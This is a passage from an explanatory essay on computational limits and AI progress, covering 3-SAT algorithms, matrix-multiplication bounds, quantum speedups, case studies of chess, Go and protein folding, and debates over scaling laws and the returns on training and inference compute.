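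The new algorithms also refute a stronger assumption, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the best running time gets ever closer to 2^n as the rules get longer. The algorithms are subexponential for rules of any fixed length. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes both hypotheses as the basis for lower bounds on a wide range of problems, including many in P. A similar assumption about rules of unlimited length is still open, but Brunner and colleagues point out that it is harder to transfer to other problems.

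The faster algorithm also speeds up some other problems, at least in theory, including vertex cover, which asks for the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains why it may not speed up others. If the chosen points must also form one connected piece, the natural translation into 3-SAT uses about n log n switches. Dividing n log n by √log n leaves n√log n, which is more than n, so the translation lengthens the running time more than the new algorithm shortens it. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) extended the speedup in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, which shows that an ordinary machine can simulate in subexponential time any computation that relies on lucky guesses.

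None of this settles whether P equals NP. The new running time is far larger than any polynomial, so 3-SAT may still lie outside P. In June 2026, Computational Complexity (2026), a long-running blog by two theorists, said the field had no viable approach to P versus NP. Researchers could not even show that satisfiability has no quadratic-time algorithm, which should be far easier than showing it has no polynomial-time one.

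### A proved limit: matrix multiplication

Theorists rely on hypotheses because they can rarely prove how much computation a problem needs. Since November 2026 they have had such a proof for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the work in running a neural network. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method recursively to blocks of larger n × n matrices reduces the number of multiplications to about n^2.81, because log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) lists later improvements that lower the exponent to 2.371177. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer has n² entries, but mathematicians have not ruled out algorithms that get arbitrarily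 close to 2.

In October 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the proof that covers every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. On 24 November, OpenAI proved the matching lower limit. The Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that any exact method for multiplying n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. The proof is by contradiction and shows that faster matrix multiplication would make it possible to check many separate lists for duplicates with fewer operations than that task requires.

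A machine a thousand times faster can multiply matrices ten times as wide in the same time by the textbook method, whose running time grows as the cube of the width. If the exponent were 2.25 instead of 3, the matrices could be about 22 times as wide, and if it were 2, about 32 times.

Practical methods are still far from this limit. The theorem implies that multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, while the textbook method uses a trillion multiplications. The algorithms that approach the limit do not close this gap for matrices of ordinary size. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, notes that the company's argument gives no matrix size at which the method would be competitive.

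Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, was less surprised by the value 2.25 than by a proof that the exponent is above 2 at all, Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. Proofs of this kind are very rare. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed another in the same paper, which shows that any circuit of simple logic gates that checks a list of length n for duplicates needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some constant a > 0. In more than fifty years, theorists had proved only lower bounds proportional to n for general circuits on comparable problems. The usual plan for proving that P differs from NP needs a much stronger bound, showing that circuits for some NP problem must grow faster than every polynomial.

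### What quantum computers could add

A quantum computer can sometimes reduce the number of steps a problem takes, which a faster ordinary machine cannot do. In 1996 Lov Grover showed that a quantum computer can find one marked item among N possibilities in about √N steps. Searching the 2^n settings of n switches this way takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so a given number of steps covers twice as many switches, but the number of steps still grows exponentially. Theorists have proved that, without information about where to look, no quantum algorithm can do substantially better.

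Grover's method applied directly to 3-SAT is slower than the best ordinary algorithm from before the refutation. It takes about 2^(0.5n) steps, while the ordinary algorithm takes 1.307^n, or about 2^(0.39n). Combining the two is faster than using either alone. The ordinary algorithm makes many independent random attempts, and Grover's method reduces the number of attempts to its square root, which brings the total to roughly 1.143^n steps. A thousandfold faster quantum computer would then handle about 52 more switches in the same time.

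Quantum computers have a much larger advantage on a few problems. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm exploits a hidden repeating pattern to factor large numbers in polynomial time, while every known method for ordinary computers takes far longer. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis suspected that speedups this large always need some structure of this kind, and they reduced part of the question to a conjecture about polynomials. Turturean proved the conjecture in November 2026 with the help of an AI system (*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*).

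The theorem concerns the number of times an algorithm reads its input. If a quantum algorithm makes T reads of a string of bits, a polynomial of degree at most 2T gives its probability of answering yes. Turturean proved that if such a polynomial varies much from one input to another, then at least one bit has a substantial influence on its value. An ordinary algorithm can use this:

1. Find the most influential bit and read it.
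2. Put its value into the polynomial, which leaves a polynomial in the remaining bits.
3. Repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant on most of the remaining inputs, and answer with its average value.

Because each bit read has substantial influence, this process ends after a number of reads that is polynomial in T. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that, for yes-or-no problems, ordinary algorithms can efficiently simulate quantum ones on most inputs, where efficiency is measured by the number of reads. Larger gains require structure, such as a guarantee that the input contains a repeating pattern. The theorem does not rule out large savings in the computation between reads. It also allows exceptions on a small share of inputs, so it does not contradict Grover's result or make it less useful.

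### Typical inputs and approximate answers

An algorithm can have an exponential worst case even if it is slow on only one input of each size. If the rules of a 3-SAT puzzle are random, whether it has a solution depends almost entirely on the number of rules per switch. Well below about 4.26, nearly every large puzzle has a solution, and well above it, almost none does. A program that only counts the rules will therefore give the right answer almost every time in those ranges, although it won't find a solution. Puzzles near the threshold are much harder. Puzzles from engineering are not random, and practical solvers often handle ones with far more switches than the worst-case bounds suggest.

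This also explains why cryptographers cannot base a code on worst-case hardness alone. A code that is impossible to break for only one key in a million is useless, so they need problems that are hard for nearly every key.

Approximate answers can be much easier too. Suppose every rule in a 3-SAT puzzle mentions three different switches. A random setting breaks a given rule only if all three switches are in the wrong position, which has a probability of 1/8. A random setting therefore satisfies 87.5% of the rules on average, with no search. But Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any share above 87.5% is NP-hard, which makes it as hard as the exact problem, even when some setting satisfies every rule.

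For other problems, the computation needed rises more gradually as accuracy improves. The Steiner tree problem asks for the shortest network that connects a set of points, with extra junctions allowed. Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, but for points on a flat surface, algorithms can get within a fraction ε of the shortest length in 2^(O(1/ε)) steps times a polynomial in the number of points. The number of steps therefore grows exponentially with 1/ε, but only polynomially with the number of points. If the constant in the exponent were 1, raising the exponential factor from 2^40 to 2^50 would reduce the guaranteed error from 2.5% to 2%, while reducing it to 0.25% would take a factor of 2^400. Each further nine of accuracy multiplies the exponent by ten, which is far worse than Karpathy's rule of equal work for each nine. This growth wouldn't matter to a company planning a cable network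 if it could accept an error of a few percent.

Finally, complexity theory describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, but some famous AI problems have only one size. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981, without relying on any unproved hypothesis, that working out who wins from an arbitrary chess position on an n × n board takes exponential time. The ordinary board is fixed at 64 squares, so their theorem sets no limit on how fast a program can play on it. A program can also beat a human champion without working out who wins with perfect play.

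## Chess, Go and protein structure: faster machines or better methods

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, so there are roughly 10^123 possible games. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10^360 possible games. A fairly small protein could in principle fold into 10^300 shapes. Nobody will ever enumerate all these possibilities. Yet a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the best Go players in 2016, and in 2020 a program predicted the shapes of most test proteins about as well as laboratories could measure them. Computers also became much faster over those years, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from the extra speed.

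### Chess: deep search and simple knowledge

McCarthy did not think that faster search would be enough for chess. He wrote in 1973 that master-level play would probably have to wait until people could give programs the general patterns that players call chess ideas. A program might work out in the abstract how a rook on the seventh rank helps a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), and use the answer in any game where the two appear together. He had also bet £250 on programs improving by 1978, and lost when David Levy, an international master, beat that year's best program.

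Chess machines reached master level in 1983 without such patterns. Belle, a Bell Labs computer with special circuits for chess, did it by examining up to 160,000 positions a second. Later research aimed partly to find out what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster, according to Hsu's *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). The result was Deep Blue, which had 480 custom chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½.

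Deep Blue could choose a move without examining every line of play. Suppose a program has found a move that leads to an even position. It tries a second move and finds a reply that would make it lose its queen. It can drop the second move without considering other replies, because the opponent needs only one good answer. This shortcut, *alpha-beta pruning*, never changes the result of the search. If the program tries the best moves first, pruning cuts the number of moves per level from 35 to about 6, the square root. In three minutes Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions, enough for about seven levels without pruning and almost fourteen with perfect pruning. In practice it averaged a little over twelve, and it followed forcing moves much further.

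Deep Blue's designers could predict roughly how much speed they needed. Under the Elo system used to rate chess players, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%. The team planned on gaining 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed, a figure from the time quoted in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). Belle's rating was about 2,250, and Deep Blue was some 1,250 times faster. By this rule, the extra speed adds about 620 points, which puts Deep Blue slightly above Kasparov's rating of about 2,800.

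Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, credit its complex *evaluation function* as well as its speed. This is the formula that scores a position at the end of a line of search, and they tried to include every consideration found in chess books. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996. Before the rematch, the team roughly doubled the speed, a gain of 60 rating points by their own rule, and enlarged the evaluation function with help from grandmasters. The two match scores imply an improvement of about 180 points, so most of the gain may have come from added chess knowledge, although six games are far too few to be sure.

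McCarthy was wrong about what master-level chess required. The machine that beat Kasparov contained a lot of chess knowledge, but in the form of thousands of numerical weights, none of which resembled a general idea.

Better programs have since made Deep Blue's hardware unnecessary. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment which suggests that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz home computer from 1994. In 2021 the program Stockfish had a rating of 3,547, 665 points above the highest rating any person has achieved. If human and computer ratings are comparable, a person with that record rating would score about 2% against Stockfish.

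### Go: learned judgement

Deep Blue's method failed at Go, partly because Go has so many possible moves. Even perfect pruning leaves about 16 moves per level, so a Go program that searched 36 billion positions would see about nine levels ahead. That is still a respectable depth, and the bigger problem was scoring the positions at the end. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. In Go, every stone has the same value, and whether a group of stones survives may depend on moves dozens of turns later. Nobody found handwritten heuristics that worked well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go.

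In 2006 Go programmers found a way to score positions without an evaluation function. *Monte Carlo tree search* plays a position out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and uses the share of wins as the score. It spends more time on moves that have scored well so far. Programs using it reached strong amateur level.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then replaced much of the randomness with learned judgement in a program called AlphaGo. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe the training:

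1. They trained a *policy network*, which gives each legal move a probability, on 30 million positions from games between people. It learned to predict the human player's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.
2. A copy of this network played against older versions of itself, and the training favoured the moves that led to wins. Without any search, the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games before each move.
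3. They then had the copy play millions of games against itself and trained a *value network* to predict the winner from a single position. They used only one position from each game, because with many positions from the same game the network had memorised results.

During a match, AlphaGo used the policy network to narrow the search. For every move, it kept the average result so far (Q), the number of visits (N) and the policy network's probability (P). It explored the move with the highest Q + u, where the bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N). A move with a probability of 0.4 therefore starts with 400 times the bonus of one with 0.001, and keeps the larger bonus until the program has visited it about 400 times. As a result, AlphaGo barely explored most of the 250 legal moves.

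The value network made the search shallower. The program stopped following a line before the end of the game and averaged the network's estimate of the position with the result of one quick playout. After repeating this many times, it played the move it had explored most.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in the match against Fan than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

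AlphaGo searched fewer positions than Deep Blue but used more computation. Its policy network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, 1,500 times as long as the simple rule it used for quick playouts. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Deep Blue's method could not have made good use of that extra power, because a machine 7,500 times faster would have searched only about three levels deeper in Go and still could not have evaluated the positions it reached.

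Silver's team also tested a version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines, with over 20 times as many processors as the single-machine version. It won 77% of its games against that version, a gain of about 210 Elo points, or roughly 150 for each tenfold increase in processors. The single-machine version had already won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

DeepMind soon removed the human games as well. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which started from random play and knew only the rules. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew 72, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Most of its computation took place in training instead, where 5,000 of Google's AI chips produced its practice games. It overtook Stockfish after four hours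 of training, but a single chip would have needed more than two years to play as many games.

The two approaches to chess later merged. Since 2020, Stockfish has combined fast alpha-beta search with a small neural network that evaluates positions. As of 2026, such programs play far better than any human.

Go programs are just as dominant in ordinary play, but they have a weakness that a human can exploit. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading program, and discovered that KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this and won 14 of 15 games against a top program in 2023. Later attempts to fix the weakness through training only partly succeeded.

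### Proteins: data and a learned prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, considered a chain of 150 amino acids, with about 300 rotations and 150 side-chain angles that can vary. Even measuring the angles fairly coarsely, he counted 10^300 possible shapes. Real proteins fold within seconds and can try at most about 10^8 shapes in that time. Levinthal concluded that they don't search at random. Neighbouring parts of the chain quickly form stable pieces, which guide the rest of the folding.

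*Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) showed with a simple model that a small preference for the right local shape is enough to make a protein's search for its folded shape feasible. The preference works like a heuristic in a search program. Suppose each of 100 links has one right position and two wrong ones. A random search needs about 3^100, or 5 × 10^47, attempts to get them all right at once. Now suppose each wrong position has slightly more energy than the right one, by twice the typical energy of heat motion, so that it occurs only 0.135 times as often. The effective number of positions per link falls from 3 to 1.27, and the number of attempts falls to about 1.27^100, or 25 billion.

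Researchers knew that proteins take a shortcut to their final shape, but not how to compute that shape. To measure progress, they started a contest called CASP in 1994. Every two years, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score, GDT-TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the prediction over the measured shape, find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place, and average the four percentages. A score of 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as an experiment.

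Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped judge the 2020 contest, report in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that first-round predictions for the hardest proteins were essentially random. Methods improved until 2002, mainly by finding related proteins whose shapes were known and copying from them. Overall progress then almost stopped until 2016. The world's fastest supercomputer became about 2,600 times faster in those fourteen years, so slow computers can't have been the only obstacle.

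Researchers made progress by using evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. A program can therefore predict which parts touch by comparing the sequences of related proteins. From about 2010, better statistics separated direct contacts from indirect correlations, and by 2017 neural networks could estimate distances from the same evidence. In 2018 the best scores on hard targets jumped from about 40 to over 60. DeepMind's first AlphaFold ranked first that year, though it had the best model for only about a third of the targets.

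Two years later, AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4. Its designers trained one network to go all the way from sequence to shape, so that every part of it learned to improve the final prediction (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). The review *Protein Structure Prediction* compares AlphaFold2 with other entrants on a different scale, from 0 to 1, where it averaged 0.91 and the next best group 0.74. Lupas's own team had tried for almost ten years to interpret its measurements of one protein, and solved the structure easily with AlphaFold2's prediction as a guide.

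DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on about 128 processor cores over a few weeks, a modest amount of computation even for 2020. But the system could not have worked without data, and Rothman (2023) stresses in *Starting at Go* that it was built on decades of laboratory work on protein structures.

AlphaFold2 solved a restricted version of the folding problem. It predicts the final shape of a single chain, but not the path by which the chain folds or how the shape changes when the protein meets other molecules. What happened next depended on the extension:

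- **Groups of proteins.** Accuracy rose enormously in the 2022 contest, when teams adapted AlphaFold to them.
- **RNA.** In 2024 neural networks still did no better than older methods on this related molecule, and both did badly unless they had a similar known structure to copy.

In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) think the main reason for the difference is that there are far fewer known RNA structures to learn from. They also report that predictions for single proteins hardly improved between 2022 and 2024, probably because most already agree with experiments as closely as the experiments allow.

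### How much does computing power explain?

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure the contribution of computing power in chess, Go, protein structure, weather forecasting and the search for oil. For each, they fitted a straight line:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Here b is the gain that goes with a tenfold increase. R², the share of variation explained, is 100% if all the results lie on the line and 0% if the line predicts them no better than their average.

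| Field | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | 22 | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 GDT-TS points | 87% |
| Oil (BP's offshore wells) | 33 | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

In every field, steady gains accompanied exponential growth in computing power. The power used rose by 38% a year in chess and by 95% a year in Go. This pattern is expected in chess because the number of positions in a search tree grows exponentially with its depth. In weather forecasting, it arises because models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the boxes in all three dimensions makes eight times as many. Thompson and colleagues warn that progress will slow in many fields if computing power stops getting cheaper.

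However, computing power can "explain" a rise in Elo ratings in the statistical sense without having caused all of it. Suppose faster machines add 100 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power, and programmers' new ideas steadily add another 142 in the time each increase takes. A regression on computing power alone will give 242 points per tenfold increase and explain nearly all the variation, even though faster machines contributed less than half of the gain. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this, since they say their figure implicitly includes the changes in methods needed to use the extra power.

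The oil result shows how poorly such a regression can separate the effects of two things that grow together. BP's computing power rose 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, or slightly more than five tenfold increases. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, the success rate should have risen by more than 200 points, which is impossible. The regression offsets this with an equally implausible decline of 14 points a year, attributed to the easy sites running out.

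Comparing changes instead of levels partly solves this problem, because it tests whether performance rose most when computing power did. The share of variation that computing power explains then falls to 24% in Go and 3% in chess. But programmers may need years to take advantage of a new machine, so a low figure does not prove that hardware was unimportant.

Holding the method fixed is more informative. The paper does this for proteins in an appendix, using data from Rosetta@home, a project that ran an older prediction method on volunteers' computers. For the hardest proteins, the text gives the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power as 3%, while the accompanying table implies about 0.3 points on the 100-point scale. Both figures are well below the 6.7 points in the main result, which is based on five systems that used different methods.

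Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by citing experiments within each field. American weather forecasters, for example, test the value of a faster computer by letting a model run for longer than they normally could. Such tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't support the exact percentages. Even in weather forecasting, methods have since changed. In 2025 the European forecasting centre began running a neural network alongside its physical model. The network uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast and is more accurate on many measures, but it learned from decades of data that physical models had helped to produce.

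### The time-leap test

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, separated machines from methods more directly. They took *SAT solvers*, programs for satisfiability puzzles such as 3-SAT, and ran old ones on a computer from 2019 and new ones on a computer from 1999. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 puzzles. The table counts the puzzles that at least one of three solvers could solve:

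| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 87 | 124 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 124 | 198 |

By this count, twenty years of hardware progress and twenty years of software progress made exactly the same difference. Individually, the new solvers on the old computer did slightly better, solving an average of 94 puzzles, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new computer.

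Starting from 87 puzzles, better hardware alone adds 37 and better software alone adds 37, but together they add 111, which gives the bottom right-hand figure. The remaining 37 came only from the combination, so they can't sensibly be credited to either one. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 solver competition, also benefited from combining new software with new hardware. It solved 195 puzzles on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where both of the other new solvers did better, perhaps because its makers had tuned it for modern machines.

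Much of the software gain came from learning during the search. When a modern solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a rule that forbids that combination in the rest of the search tree.

Developers had often used this set of puzzles to tune their solvers, which favours the new software. Every solver used a single processor core, although much of the growth in computing power since 2005 has come from using many cores at once. Fichte and colleagues chose puzzles of medium difficulty so that both teams could solve some, and they caution that other puzzles might give a different result.

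### What exhaustive computation has settled

Very large computations have settled a few problems completely, but even these skipped nearly all the possibilities. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if both players make no mistakes. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but the proof needed about one in five million of them, because showing that a player can avoid losing requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. The work still took 18 years, with as many as 200 computers running at once.

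In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to find out whether each whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 and impossible once 7,825 is included. There are about 10^2,355 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825. They used heuristics to split the problem into about a million cases, which 800 processors finished in two days, and the proof took up 200 terabytes.

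Chess has some 10^47 positions, and nobody has solved it except for endings with a few pieces.

### Moravec and Sutton

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, had argued since 1976 that AI's main problem was a shortage of computing power. In 1998 he estimated that the retina does the work of about a billion computer instructions a second. Because the brain is about 75,000 times heavier, he calculated that matching it would take roughly 10^14 instructions a second. He expected that much computing power to become affordable in the 2020s, and software to keep pace as researchers got better machines to experiment on.

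He was about right on the hardware, since a single high-end graphics chip could perform 10^14 operations a second by 2022. Deep Blue also fits his view well, because its designers mostly made a known method faster, but the long standstill in protein prediction does not fit it.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, made a different argument in his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually overtake this approach. He named two such methods, search and learning, and used chess and Go as examples. On his view, the programs that win are those whose results keep improving with more computation. He thought most programs stop improving, and he did not claim that existing ones would succeed if they ran faster.

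The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people had merely moved their ingenuity into designing networks and preparing data. DeepMind's own account gives this some support. AlphaGo's type of network treats every part of the board alike, and Silver and colleagues point out that this suits the rules of Go. AlphaFold2's design incorporated knowledge of evolution and three-dimensional geometry.

Later versions mostly moved in Sutton's direction, relying less on built-in knowledge. AlphaZero dropped several features specific to Go and still won 60 of 100 games against a version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. AlphaFold3, in 2024, removed some of the built-in geometry and was modestly more accurate. Both systems still needed data, however, and games are a poor guide to how easily other problems can supply it. A Go program can produce unlimited practice games because the rules determine who won.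 No one can generate RNA structures that way, because they have to be measured by experiment, and a faster computer does not change that.

On balance, the three cases support Sutton more than Moravec, though data was also important. Hardware mattered in all three, and AlphaGo would have been far too slow on 1997 machines. But hardware growth helped predict timing only in chess, where the method already existed and engineers could estimate how much speed they needed. Before AlphaGo, many experts thought a program was at least ten years from beating a professional at Go, and the CASP scores up to 2016 gave no sign of a solution by 2020.

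## Training compute: what it buys and how much more there can be

Machines and methods improved over the same years in chess, Go and protein structure, so we can't separate their effects using the figures for those fields. With language models, researchers can test the effect of compute more cleanly by training a family of models in the same way, giving each a different amount of compute and comparing the results.

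An OpenAI team that included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who both later co-founded Anthropic, did this in 2020. They found that loss, the average of −log *p* over held-out text, fell along a *power law*, which means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by the same number:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Researchers call an equation like this a *scaling law*. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute, and halving it again takes another factor of a million.

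### Ord's case that the returns are poor

Toby Ord, the philosopher who questioned OpenAI's recent loss figures, thinks people have misread these laws. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. By this measure, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the training text as the 11th, and the number of *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside the network) as the 13th. Powers above 3 are rare in algorithms that computer scientists consider practical. OpenAI's charts obscured this because both axes were logarithmic and each line ran from corner to corner, although the loss only halved while compute grew a millionfold.

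Ord also points out that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each model was visibly better than the last, but in most fields people would be alarmed if a visible improvement took 70 times the resources. The accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on a mathematics contest rose linearly as compute grew exponentially, as one would expect from brute-force search.

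Ord accepts that AI has advanced quickly. He attributes this to companies starting from small budgets, being able to afford to multiply them many times, and expecting the results to be worth it. On this view, progress has been impressive per year but not per dollar. Ord told 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and runs a podcast, that another halving would take a million times more compute, and that the one after that would probably be "game over".

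The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if the 2020 equation still describes the returns and halving the loss is a sensible unit of progress.

### How the 2020 law looks now

In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a curve with a floor:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. A and B are constants, and E is the floor. Under this equation, the best way to use more compute is to increase N and D in roughly equal proportion. OpenAI had recommended using most of the extra compute to increase model size, partly because its test models were too small to give reliable exponents.

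Because the loss has a floor, it makes more sense to measure how fast the gap above it shrinks as compute grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093 for this gap in their own small models. DeepMind's curve implies 0.154.

| Curve | Exponent | Extra compute to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss, OpenAI 2020 | 0.05 | about 1,000,000 times |
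| Gap above the floor, Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |
| Gap above the floor, DeepMind 2022 | 0.154 | about 90 times |

The first row is not directly comparable with the other two. If the floor is 1.9 and the loss is 2.3, halving the gap brings the loss to 2.1, a fall of only 9%. Ord noticed that DeepMind's curve bends away from a straight line and took this as a sign of even worse returns. His reading is fair for total loss, but a floor would produce the same bend under any training method.

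The newer equation also shows why a huge increase in compute might be hard to use. If N and D each grow with the square root of compute, a millionfold increase in compute calls for a thousand times as much text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A thousand times that is about 15 quadrillion, and the stock of public human writing is probably a few hundred trillion. Models would have to generate the rest, or developers would have to use another kind of training.

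### What a small fall in loss can buy

Models have become much more useful without their loss being halved. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. Under the 2020 law, the 23% fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would take about 200 times as much compute with no improvement in methods, far less than the million times needed to halve the loss.

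A small change in the average can matter this much because most tokens are easy. Suppose that in a passage of 100 tokens, 99 follow from grammar and common phrases, and one depends on understanding the argument. A better model raises the probability of that one token from 1% to 50% and does no better on the others. Its average loss falls by only ln(50)/100, or about 0.04, even though it now gets the crucial step right half the time instead of almost never.

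The same effect compounds over a long task. If a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each right with probability 0.9, a whole attempt succeeds about once in 38,000 tries. With probability 0.99, it succeeds about once in three. Running the weaker model about 14,000 times as often would make up the difference, provided something can check the answers. A good heuristic has a similar effect on a search tree.

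So the reply to Ord is a good one, but it makes forecasting harder, because scaling laws predict loss and nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss. Pachocki acknowledges this, though he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. Mowshowitz doubts that lower loss caused the jump in mathematics at all, since many other things about the models were improving at the same time.

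Comparisons between models support that doubt. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capabilities index (137 against 149). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test data but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's December post.

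Pretraining loss has also begun to fall faster without a matching speed-up in ability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Scores on the capabilities index did not speed up nearly as much. So although a lower loss is good evidence of a better starting point for later training, it does not turn into ability at a fixed rate.

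### Compute spent on practice and on answers

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Reasoning models learned to write long chains of thought this way. Companies can therefore also use compute for reinforcement learning and for working out each answer, and the 2020 scaling laws cover neither.

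Ord thinks the returns from reinforcement learning are also poor. In *How well does RL scale?* (Ord, 2025), he argued that it helps mainly by letting models think for longer, and that it improves answers of a fixed length only a little. A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. Since growth in pretraining compute had also stalled, he expected less progress from compute and longer timelines.

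His favourite example is an early version of o3 attempting visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI test. A person will solve one for less than $5, while the preview model spent thousands of dollars on each at its highest setting. In December 2025 the organisation behind the test reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had done slightly better at about $12 a puzzle, some 390 times cheaper than a year earlier. The exponential curve therefore held for one model at one time, and a better model shifted the whole curve.

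Whether recent progress depends on ever more expensive answers is still disputed. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that it probably doesn't. A commenter there suggests checking this by comparing how fast the cost of METR's tasks doubles with how fast their length doubles. If cost grows no faster than length, the cost of having a model do an hour's worth of human work is not rising.

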